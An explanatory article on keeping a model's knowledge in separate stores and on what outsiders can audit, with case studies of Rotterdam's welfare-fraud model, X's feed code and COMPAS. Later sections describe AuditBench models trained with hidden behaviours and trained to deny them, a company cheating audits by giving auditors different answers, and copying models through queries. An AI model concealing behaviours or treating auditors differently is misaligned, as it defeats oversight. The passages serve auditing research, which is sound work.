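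p(w) = λ · p_store(w) + (1 − λ) · p_model(w)

Suppose the text so far is "Napoleon was born in", the store gives "Ajaccio" a probability of 0.8, the model gives it 0.1, and λ is 0.25. The combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. Each entry records only that a certain token followed a certain context, so the store is not a list of facts. The store also treats grammar and facts alike, which is why *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) objects to its "constant, indiscriminate look-ups".

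Retrieval does not always help. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple tested it on a model with 1.4 billion weights in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025). Passages from Wikipedia raised the model's average score on tests of specific knowledge from 46.9% to 49.2%, but required 1.7 times the computation. Passages from the model's own training data, 70 terabytes of web text, lowered the score to 46.1%. The researchers used a basic form of retrieval and models not trained to follow instructions, so a modern chatbot would probably gain more.

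### Training a model not to memorise facts

One reason to store facts outside a model's weights is that the weights can hold only a limited amount. *KARLA* (2026), which trains a model to answer from a database its user already owns, cites an estimate of about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with seven billion weights could hold at most about 1.75 gigabytes of facts.

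Zhao and colleagues tried to keep facts out of the weights. They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, trained a smaller model on the result, and used that model to mark about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text. This gave them a database of 54.6 million triples like those in GPTKB. In the marked text, for example, the lookup (Napoleon, birthplace) comes just before "Ajaccio".

Training normally penalises a model for every token it predicts badly. Zhao and colleagues left out the set M of tokens that came from the database:

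L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over every t not in M

Training therefore rewards the model for querying Napoleon's birthplace and continuing sensibly from the answer, but not for predicting "Ajaccio". When the trained model generates text, it stops at such points and produces a query, and a program inserts the closest match from the database.

The model with the database had 382 million weights. A trusted source supported 31.9% of the statements in the biographies it wrote, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has seven billion weights. Ordinary retrieval was still better for some purposes. In a comparison of slightly smaller models, a model using ordinary retrieval correctly completed 75.8% of a set of factual sentences, compared with 58.7% for the model with the database.

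Feldman and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier design, replaced the written query with a list of activations. To look up a fact, their model produces a special marker, and a program searches the store using the activations at that point. Each entry has a list of numbers as its key and a short piece of text copied from a source document. The store has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with web pages added. On a set of difficult factual questions, a model with 360 million weights scored 21.2%, compared with 5.6% for a model of the same size that used triples.

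The higher score comes with some loss of transparency. An auditor can see which text the model received but can no longer read the model's query. An entry may also be only a date, which is hard to interpret without the source document, whereas a triple is a complete statement.

Feldman and colleagues then switched the store off. These are the results for their model with 360 million weights, trained on web text:

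| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| Questions about lesser-known subjects | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| Difficult factual questions | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| Completing factual sentences | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| Supported statements in biographies | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |

They conclude from the large drops that the facts have moved out of the weights, but the comparison with the ordinary model is more mixed. On trivia and sentence completion, the model without its store scores clearly lower than the ordinary one, so the training did keep facts out of the weights. On lesser-known subjects the two score almost the same, which suggests that a model this small memorises few such facts anyway. Without its store, the model can still complete a third of the factual sentences, so many facts remain in its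 weights and the store is not a full inventory of the model's knowledge.

Individual facts are easy to delete. In a standard test with invented people, Feldman and colleagues removed the relevant entries, and the model's answers became statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never learned about these people. The deletion required no training and did not harm the model's other abilities. Deletion can only work for facts that the annotation program marked, because any fact it missed would enter the weights as usual.

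### Stores that nobody can read

Engineers can also detach a store of numbers only, though this does not make the knowledge explicit. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example called Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University.

Engram is a table of vectors (lists of numbers) that the model looks up using the last two or three tokens of the text. A fixed formula converts these tokens into row numbers, and the program joins the vectors from those rows into one. The model compares this vector with its current activations to calculate a number between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the vector to add to them. When a text reaches "Princess of Wales", for example, the model retrieves a stored vector for the phrase, whereas an ordinary model needs several layers to work out that these words belong together.

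Nobody can correct an error about the Princess of Wales by looking her up in this table. Its rows contain numbers learned in training, and unrelated phrases can share a row because there are far more possible phrases than rows.

When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, their model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They take this to confirm that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. But the model was never trained without the table, which also helps it recognise names. With the table off, the model may fail a question because it doesn't recognise a name, even if the answer is still in its weights.

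The table also seems to do more than store facts. Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in the table. The table raised the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 50.9% to 55.9%, but it raised the score on questions about lesser-known subjects only from 19.2% to 19.4%. They suggest that the table saves the early layers work and leaves more of the network free for reasoning. A table with 100 billion weights, kept in a computer's ordinary memory, slowed a model with eight billion weights by only 2.8%.

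Pouransari and colleagues separated knowledge by how common it is. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until the fourth level had 65,536 groups. They then attached blocks of extra weights to groups at some of these levels. For each question, a program finds the matching groups and adds their blocks to a main model. The largest version has 1.4 billion weights in the main model and 21.1 billion in the blocks, and it uses 153 million of the block weights at a time.

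Each block learns only from documents on its own topic, so training on other topics doesn't overwrite rare facts. The main model learns from everything and mostly retains what is common. The blocks raised accuracy from 17% to 83% on the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training data. On the tests of specific knowledge, the model scored 52.4% with the blocks, compared with 49.2% with Wikipedia passages, and the blocks required only 1.1 times the original computation. They take up 42 gigabytes, twice as much as the Wikipedia text.

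In a smaller version, disabling the best-matching sixteenth of the extra weights cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. An owner could use this to restrict access to a subject. Removing a single fact this way would also remove other knowledge, because each block of weights holds what the model learned from a whole group of documents.

### Withdrawing one source

A hospital or newspaper may be willing to contribute to a model if it can keep its data and withdraw later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed FlexOlmo for this purpose at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes open models. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain several alternative modules, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

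Developers usually train all the experts together on pooled data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner receives the same public model of seven billion weights and trains one new expert alongside it on private data. The public model's weights stay fixed, so every expert is trained to work with the same model. The owner then sends back the expert without sharing the data.

Shi and colleagues tested this with seven collections that stood in for private data, including news, academic papers and Reddit posts. The public model alone averaged 42.4 across their tests, and the combined model averaged 52.4. In a smaller trial with four collections, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on all the same data in one place scored 51.5 but needed twice the computation. A version trained on half the data, with the same computation as FlexOlmo, scored 46.3.

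An owner can withdraw their data by having the expert trained on it deleted. The public model and the other experts never trained on that data, so nothing else needs correcting. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

The experts are as unreadable as any other weights, but people can still extract training data from them. Shi and colleagues had models continue the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, ten times each. A model trained directly on the collection reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost word for word, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7%, and a model not trained on the collection reproduced 0.1%. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect the weights.

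Giving each source its own expert would be impractical with millions of sources. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) treated each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Each MLP in their model has 500 units that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. When the model trains on an article, the article's title determines which 100 units from the pool are active. These 100 units quickly learn what is specific to the article because little other text changes them, while the 500 shared units learn what many articles have in common.

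When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's units, the model lost the facts that appeared only in that article but kept those that other articles repeated. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same. Switching off units suits a newspaper that wants to withdraw an article, but it is less useful to a person who wants a private address removed, because the address may appear in several sources.

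The design also resisted relearning better than unlearning after training did. Ghosal and colleagues trained another model on the Harry Potter books, switched off the units for the books, and then trained it on some of the text again. It relearned the text at about the same pace as a model that had never seen the books. An ordinary model that had supposedly unlearned the books recovered that knowledge within ten training steps. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which introduced the underlying method, argues that memorised text often relies on general abilities, so removing it later tends to damage those abilities too.

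However, switching units off leaves their weights in the file, and anyone who has the file and knows the article's title can switch them on again. An owner could instead set the weights to zero, but repeated deletions could damage what the model has learned from other articles. If six million articles each use 100 units from a pool of 8,000, each unit is shared by about 75,000 articles. The developer must also define the sources before training, so a model divided by article cannot easily handle a request about one paragraph.

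### Models that people can read

A model that makes predictions from a table of patient or customer records may not need an unreadable part at all. In the best-known example, from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models, a set of readable rules, rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have denied them that treatment.

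A neural network was the most accurate model in that project, but the researchers decided against using it on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, with a generalised additive model, the type that Tan and colleagues later used to audit COMPAS:

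score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can look at the curve f for each factor, and the model also includes a few terms for pairs of factors. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could see it and set it to zero without retraining the model. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because related factors could take over part of its effect. Someone still has to know enough medicine to recognise that a term is dangerous. The readable model was about as accurate as the unreadable ones it was compared with.

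An additive model needs each input to mean something on its own, and a single pixel of an X-ray does not. In concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the network estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a knee has bone spurs or a narrowed joint. Another part predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that estimate and see how the prediction changes.

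These models have a problem called leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. The concept estimates are usually probabilities, and small differences between them can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a probability of 0.61 for X-rays from one hospital and 0.64 for those from another, where patients tend to be sicker. The final part of the model can learn to use the difference, while a doctor reads both numbers as "probably has bone spurs". The explanation then omits something that affected the prediction. Rounding each estimate to yes or no removes much of the hidden information, but can make the model less accurate if the chosen concepts leave out something important.

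### Can facts move out while skills stay behind?

These designs might suggest that facts can leave the weights and skills cannot. The experiment by Merullo and colleagues on an ordinary language model provides a partial test, because they removed the weight components most associated with memorised text and measured what was left:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
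| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit separates recitation from reasoning quite well but leaves most of the facts in place. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

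Arithmetic is a skill, yet the edit damaged it more than the recall of facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or exact calculation may depend on weights that do little else. Either way, the division in the weights seems to be between narrow and widely shared abilities rather than between facts and skills.

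Skills can also be detached. FlexOlmo's score on mathematics tests rose from 8.2 to 48.5 when Shi and colleagues added the experts, and the mathematics expert scored 53.1 by itself. The owner of that expert can withdraw it, although nobody can read the skill it contains. Some skills can be stored in readable form or handled by a separate tool, as a calculator could have added up the sheep. Gao and colleagues count programs and written workflows as explicit knowledge of how to do something.

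The skills needed to use an external store of facts, such as interpreting a question and deciding when to look something up, remain in the weights and are much harder to write out than the facts. Most of the errors that Feldman and colleagues' model made on lesser-known subjects came from retrieving the wrong entry. Forcing the model to look something up before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so it had often answered without a lookup when one would have helped.

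### How close are these designs to the strongest models?

All these experiments used models much smaller than the strongest current ones. The largest model had 360 million weights in Feldman and colleagues' experiments, one billion in Ghosal and colleagues', and 1.4 billion in Pouransari and colleagues' main experiments. FlexOlmo has 37 billion and the largest Engram model 39.5 billion, while Cheng and colleagues note that leading mixture-of-experts models have hundreds of billions. Feldman and colleagues report that their small model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the difficult factual questions, but their model looked the answers up, and the test is meant to measure what models know from memory.

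Developers also train commercial models further after the models have learned from general text, for instance to follow instructions, and this could undo the separation. Feldman and colleagues search their store with the model's own activations, which change when the weights do, and they have not yet worked out how to adapt the store. Ghosal and colleagues also leave open how to keep each source's knowledge in place during later training.

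A developer can add a separate knowledge store to a finished model. Pouransari and colleagues attached memory blocks to Gemma 3, a small Google model, without changing its weights, and raised its accuracy on atomic numbers from 1.7% to 49.2%. The original weights still hold whatever the model had already learned, so an auditor would still have to examine them.

Engram looks the most attractive to commercial developers because it improves scores across many tasks and barely slows the model, but people cannot read its table. Researchers have tested human-readable stores only on models about a hundredth of Engram's size.

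## What can outsiders check when only part of a system is disclosed?

Few current systems keep their knowledge in a separate, readable store. Outsiders usually have to work with whatever the owner releases, which may be a description, some source code, a way to query the system or, very rarely, the weights.

| What the owner discloses | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
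| Documentation | The stated purpose, test results and known failures | Whether the statements are true |
| List of inputs | Whether the system uses forbidden factors, or close substitutes for them | How much each input counts, and in which direction |
| Source code without weights | Rules that programmers wrote by hand, and the training procedure | What the model learned from its data |
| Records of scores and outcomes | How often the system was wrong, and about whom | Why it was wrong |
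| Black-box access | How the output changes when one input changes | Behaviour on inputs nobody tried |
| Weights, with the code to run them | Any input, in private and without limit, and the activations | Where the learned patterns came from |
| Weights, training data and source code | Also whether the data resemble the people the system judges | Whether the owner really uses this model |

The two-unit credit network from earlier shows how much the middle rows differ. A lender could publish its list of inputs and its source code without revealing that, for a cautious borrower with a clean record, using more credit lowers the risk score. An outsider with black-box access could discover this with two queries, since a clean borrower scores −2 when using no credit and −2.4 when using a tenth of the limit. But the outsider would have to think of testing that group, whereas someone with the weights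 could work out every such range.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model took 315 inputs about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, and returned a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some investigations included home visits, and people could lose their benefits over small errors.

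Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain a system of this kind. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes more than a hundred public records requests in eight European countries. Rotterdam was the most open from the start. It sent the source code for training the model, the list of inputs with their relative importance, its own performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists. The reporters searched the code and found that the trained model itself was missing, so they could not calculate any scores.

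The city refused to release the model file, arguing that fraudsters could use it to game the system. The reporters replied that people can hardly change most of the inputs, and that the most influential one was age. During a year of negotiations, the city agreed at different points to create synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, so that the reporters could train a similar model, and to let them run tests on the real data on a disconnected computer and take away only summary results. It backed out both times. An independent committee heard the reporters' appeal in September 2022, and days later the city agreed to hand over the model file.

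Rotterdam released the training data by accident. The city had refused to share the data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of histograms showing how many people had each value of each input. The reporters found the rows of real data used to draw the charts in the page's code. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam later confirmed the leak and asked the reporters to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, they decided to keep the data for the analysis and delete it after publication. The leak did not include the labels, which recorded whether investigators had found that each person had broken the rules.

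### Rebuilding the scores

The model file contained 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each, so a full reading would have meant following as many as 4,500 questions and adding up the results. The reporters ran the file on records of their choice instead. To find out what sex contributed, they made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. A model passes this test, called controlled statistical parity, if

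P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c)

where C stands for all the other characteristics. They counted a person as flagged if the score would have been in the top tenth of the training data.

Changing one input alone can create an impossible person, such as a parent with no children. The reporters studied the source code and the data, found more than 130 dependencies between inputs, and changed linked inputs together. They also repeated the tests on synthetic records and got mostly similar results.

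With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as people with good Dutch. The result for parents shows why the controlled test matters. In the real data, parents appeared in the flagged group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things parents have in common. Effects also added up, so a profile combining a migrant background, motherhood and money problems was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man's.

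Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* appeared in March 2023 alongside a series with WIRED and an interactive reconstruction of the scoring system. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests before it stopped using the model.

### Which findings needed which material

| Finding | Material it required |
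|---|---|
| The model used sex, language and caseworkers' comments | List of inputs |
| Age counted nearly three times as much as the next input | The city's evaluations |
| The model found fraud only 50% better than random selection | The city's evaluations |
| The city had written a test for unequal treatment but not used it | Source code, and the city's confirmation |
| Women scored higher than men with the same record | Model file and realistic records |
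| The training data included only 52 people under 27 | Training data |
| Whether the model wrongly accused women more often | Labels, which the city withheld |

Much of this did not require the weights. A council member with the list of inputs could have objected to the use of language, and one with the evaluations could have asked why the city was using such a weak model. The comparison of men and women required only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit altered records and see the scores. Having the file helped because the city could not monitor the queries, limit their number or change the results.

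Querying the model, however extensively, could not have revealed the shortage of young people in its training data. The dataset included 52 people under 27, while a representative one of the same size would have included about 880. Despite having so few examples to learn from, the model gave young people the highest scores and relied on age more than on anything else. Lighthouse Reports could measure that reliance with the model file, but needed the data to see how few examples supported it.

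The missing labels were the biggest gap. Without them, the reporters could show that the model treated groups differently, but not that it made more mistakes about some groups than others. If young people or women really broke the rules more often, an accurate model would also give them higher scores. The data also overstated fraud, with about half the people labelled as rule-breakers, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Scores in the data were therefore higher than in the city as a whole, and the reporters' threshold only approximated the real one.

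Few authorities go as far as Rotterdam did. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes how US agencies regularly refuse such requests on trade secret grounds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, obtained contracts that required the supplier of a fraud-detection product called Fraudcaster to run validation tests, but the agencies would not release the results.

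### What has X published?

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much more code than Rotterdam, and did so voluntarily. The code concerns the "For You" feed, which selects posts for each user. A trained model predicts how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on, and the system combines these probabilities into a score:

score = Σ cᵢ × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of action *i* and cᵢ is a coefficient that X sets. News reports often call these coefficients "weights", which has caused confusion about what X has released. The coefficients are configuration values that X can change at any time, whereas the model's weights determine the probabilities.

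| Release | What X published | Weights of the live ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for the feed and for training the models; the coefficients, separately | No |
| September 2025 | A large update to the code, with every coefficient set to 0 by default | No |
| January 2026 | A rewritten system built around a new model, Phoenix | No |
| May 2026 | A small trained version, "mini Phoenix" | No |
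| August 2026 | The working coefficients, filters, and the code that trains and runs Phoenix | Apparently not |

Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that, for the first release, Twitter could not publish the trained models or their data without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not run the models to find out why a particular post had reached a particular person. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that outsiders could follow the structure of the January 2026 version but not how it judged content. In May, X (2026) added the mini version, a two-layer model in a file of about three gigabytes. People can run it, but its output does not show how the full model would rank the same posts.

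The August release was the most informative. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the coefficients, including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X explained in a note the next day that the coefficients multiply probabilities, not actual likes and reports, and that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

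Suppose the model gives a post a 4% chance of a like, 0.5% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.002% of a report. These contribute 0.020, 0.025, 0.020 and −0.005, for a total of 0.060. The report has the smallest effect on the total despite its very large coefficient. If the model instead estimated an 8% chance of a like, the total would be 0.080 and the post would move up. Anyone can now do this arithmetic, but the probabilities come from Phoenix. The only source found that directly addresses Phoenix's trained weights after the August release is an anonymous guide called *What's missing*. It lists them among the parts that X withheld, along with the prompts for Grok, X's language model, which helps to classify posts.

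X published synthetic data that people can use to train their own small version of its model. Rotterdam once agreed to something similar, which would have produced a model similar but not identical to the city's. Narayanan explains that this is a poor substitute because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

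### What can an auditor learn from code alone?

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the September 2025 version, about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They then sorted the components by how much an outsider can learn:

- For some, both the rule and its numbers are public, such as the rule that removes posts older than 48 hours.
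- For others, the rule is public but X can override its numbers. One lowers the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, by default to 75%.
- Some appear only as a call to an outside service, so the auditor sees what goes in and what comes back. The ranking model is one of these.
- A few are just names, such as a table of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes to users.

Researchers examining the code X published for its feed found 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on something X did not publish. Most decisions about which posts users see, and in what order, depended on one of these unpublished parts. Another 36 settings looked like dead ends but belonged to old code that the new feed no longer uses. An auditor who did not check whether the code was still in use could have accused X of things it had stopped doing.

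Outsiders can still answer some questions from the code. One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left or right, and according to a comment in the code, it does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can also log how many left- and right-leaning posts each user saw, and the code does not show whether anything outside the release uses those logs.

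X's treatment of paying subscribers shows how knowledge can move out of readable code and into weights. In 2023, the code multiplied the score of a post from a subscriber with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone could read those numbers, although Narayanan warned that doubling a score does not double the audience. By 2025, the code no longer applied the multipliers, and the checkmark had become an input to the ranking model. The model may have learned to favour subscribers strongly, slightly or not at all. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off, much like the Rotterdam test, but that requires access to the model. X says its 2026 system has no hand-written features, so outsiders can learn even less from reading the code.

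Published coefficients also go out of date. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X cut the coefficient for replies from 13.5 to 5, so a reply that counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 counted ten times as much in August 2026. Mick, a user who follows each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the coefficient for "not interested" then moved from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps by about the start of December. X published these changes, which is a clear improvement on the years when it hardly updated the code. But Mick also found that one switch was missing from the public code, so Mick could not tell whether a new penalty for posts that fish for replies was active.

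### COMPAS and the limits of records

With COMPAS, the US court score discussed earlier, outsiders had the opposite of X's disclosure. They had real defendants' scores and records of who was later arrested again, but not the code or the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, ProPublica found in these records that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely to be labelled low-risk.

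Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the score by pointing out that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both sides could be correct. If *r* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk labels that are right, and *c* the share of reoffenders who get one, then

share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × c

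Suppose *v* and *c* are both 60% in two groups of 1,000 people, but 500 people reoffend in the first group and 300 in the second. In the first group, the score labels 300 reoffenders and 200 others as high risk, so it wrongly labels 40% of the 500 people who don't reoffend. In the second, it labels 180 reoffenders and 120 others as high risk, so it wrongly labels about 17% of the 700 who don't reoffend. If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that has equally reliable high-risk labels in both groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders in each must wrongly label a larger share of non-reoffenders in one group.

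Disclosing the weights of COMPAS would not have settled this argument, because the two sides disagreed about which kind of equality a fair score should have. The records were enough to calculate both kinds, but not to show whether COMPAS relied on race or on something related to it, as Rudin objected and as Tan and colleagues found when they tried to imitate the score. In Rotterdam, by contrast, the reporters could measure the direct effect of a person's sex on the score, but without outcomes they could not calculate the kind of error rates ProPublica had published for COMPAS.

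### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits of AI systems. They want auditors to also have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which includes code, documentation and details of how the owner uses the system. Bekavac and Mayer similarly argue that testing a social media system's outputs can show how it behaves but not why.

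Earlier experiments support this view. Lee and colleagues needed the weights to expose their model's hidden Korean, and Gekhman and colleagues needed activations to detect facts that a model did not produce when asked. Weights also help an auditor search for failures, because the auditor can use them to calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest in a given direction. With only black-box access, the auditor has to find such inputs by trial and error. Outside-the-box access can reveal further details, such as the 52 young people in Rotterdam's data.

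Tests from outside can measure a system's effects, which are arguably what the public mainly cares about. On X, researchers using artificial accounts found a right-leaning bias in new users' feeds before the 2024 US election, and a randomised experiment showed that the ranking amplified hostile content about political opponents. None of X's code releases would have revealed either effect. Owners object that wider access endangers trade secrets and users' privacy, and could help people evade moderation. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to refuse access to a few auditors bound to secrecy.

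*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well auditors can find behaviours that researchers have hidden in a model. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. The researchers trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked, then had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Surprisingly, the most effective tools needed only black-box access to the suspect model. They used other language models to write many varied prompts for it. The agent found behaviours more easily when models had learned them from artificial documents than from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confessing made the search harder.

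A tool may fail to find a behaviour in such a benchmark because the model does not reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 AuditBench models behaved as described. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model after allowing for chance. Only seven passed. The paper's own method worked on all seven, but it needs white-box access because it trains a limited number of the model's weights a little further.

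Black-box questioning therefore works better than its critics might expect, at least for behaviours that the right prompt can trigger. An auditor needs more than questioning to find suppressed knowledge or flaws in the training data. The benchmark's models also gave the investigator the same answers they would have given anyone else, whereas in real audits a model may answer the auditor differently.

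### Different answers for the auditor

Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that detected official emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner during them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cheat an audit this way more easily, because it can see which account sends each question. It could send an auditor's questions to a second, fairer model. If it didn't know who the auditor was, it could look for telltale patterns, such as two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. This is fairwashing applied to the decisions themselves. The auditor would correctly report that the answers it received were fair, but other users would get answers from the original model.

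To detect it, the auditor needs some answers that the company gave to people it did not suspect. Suppose customers of a bank share their loan applications and the bank's decisions, and the auditor submits the same applications through the official audit connection. If the bank changes a share *m* of its answers for auditors, the chance that *n* randomly chosen applications reveal at least one difference is

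1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the bank changed as many answers as the surrogate in the earlier fairwashing example, *m* would be 3.6%, so 20 customers would have a 52% chance of exposing the bank and 100 customers a 97% chance. A difference is only a reason to investigate, since the bank may have updated its model in the meantime. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor would have to compare how often each kind of answer occurs.

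A bank could defeat this check by using its records to recognise resubmitted applications, repeating its original answers to them, and saving fairer answers for new cases. The auditor could respond by submitting a case through the audit connection first, then having a volunteer with the same details apply as an ordinary customer. Researchers who study social media already use sock puppets, accounts that pose as ordinary users, although Bekavac and Mayer note that such methods face legal and ethical limits. False loan applications would raise their own legal problems.

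An owner who hands over the weights can no longer change individual answers, but could hand over the wrong model. Rotterdam's case suggests a way to check. The Pulitzer Center account describes how some welfare recipients used European data protection law to obtain their own risk scores and the inputs behind them. Anyone with the model file could enter those inputs and compare the results. If the scores matched to several decimal places for a few dozen people, the city could hardly have supplied a different model. The scores would have to come from the same version of the model, because Rotterdam retrained it every year and the reporters had only the version from 2020 and 2021.

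Outsiders cannot yet do the same with X. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the reach of their posts, but labels are only one part of the ranking. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in July to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matches the public code. The reviewers would need to see the live system, unless X could supply a cryptographic proof of which model produced a given answer.

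## How much can be disclosed before the model can be copied?

Owners who refuse to disclose a model often say competitors could copy it, or the people it scores could game it. Rotterdam gave the second reason for withholding its fraud model. Whether either argument is right depends on the type of model and what the owner would disclose.

The five-factor scorecard described earlier is an extreme case. Its table of points explains every decision, and a rival bank with the table has the whole model. A less readable model is revealed more gradually through its answers, because each one rules out weights that would have produced a different answer. After enough answers, only one model may be left, apart from equivalent versions with the hidden units swapped or rescaled.

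### Solving for the weights

Suppose a bank uses logistic regression to estimate the risk of default from two inputs: x₁, the share of the credit limit in use, and x₂, the applicant's mortgage as a multiple of annual income. The model calculates

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, as it does in a linear probe. Anyone who sees the exact probability p can undo this step:

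ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is then a known number, so each answer gives one linear equation in the three unknowns w₁, w₂ and b. An outsider submits three invented applications:

| x₁ | x₂ | Reported risk | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.743% | −3.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 26.894% | −1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 18.243% | −1.5 |

The first answer gives b = −3, the second gives w₁ = 2 and the third gives w₂ = 1.5. The outsider can now calculate any applicant's risk just as the bank does. The three applications have to differ enough to determine all three values. If none of the applicants had a mortgage, for example, the outsider could not work out w₂.

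In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method to copy logistic regressions with up to 112 inputs. Copying a model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 answers, regardless of how many people's records it was trained on. The copies took 41 queries on average and made the same decision as the original in every test. The researchers also copied models they had trained on commercial services. One of these, a decision tree for credit risk, took 1,150 queries and less than 11 minutes to copy.

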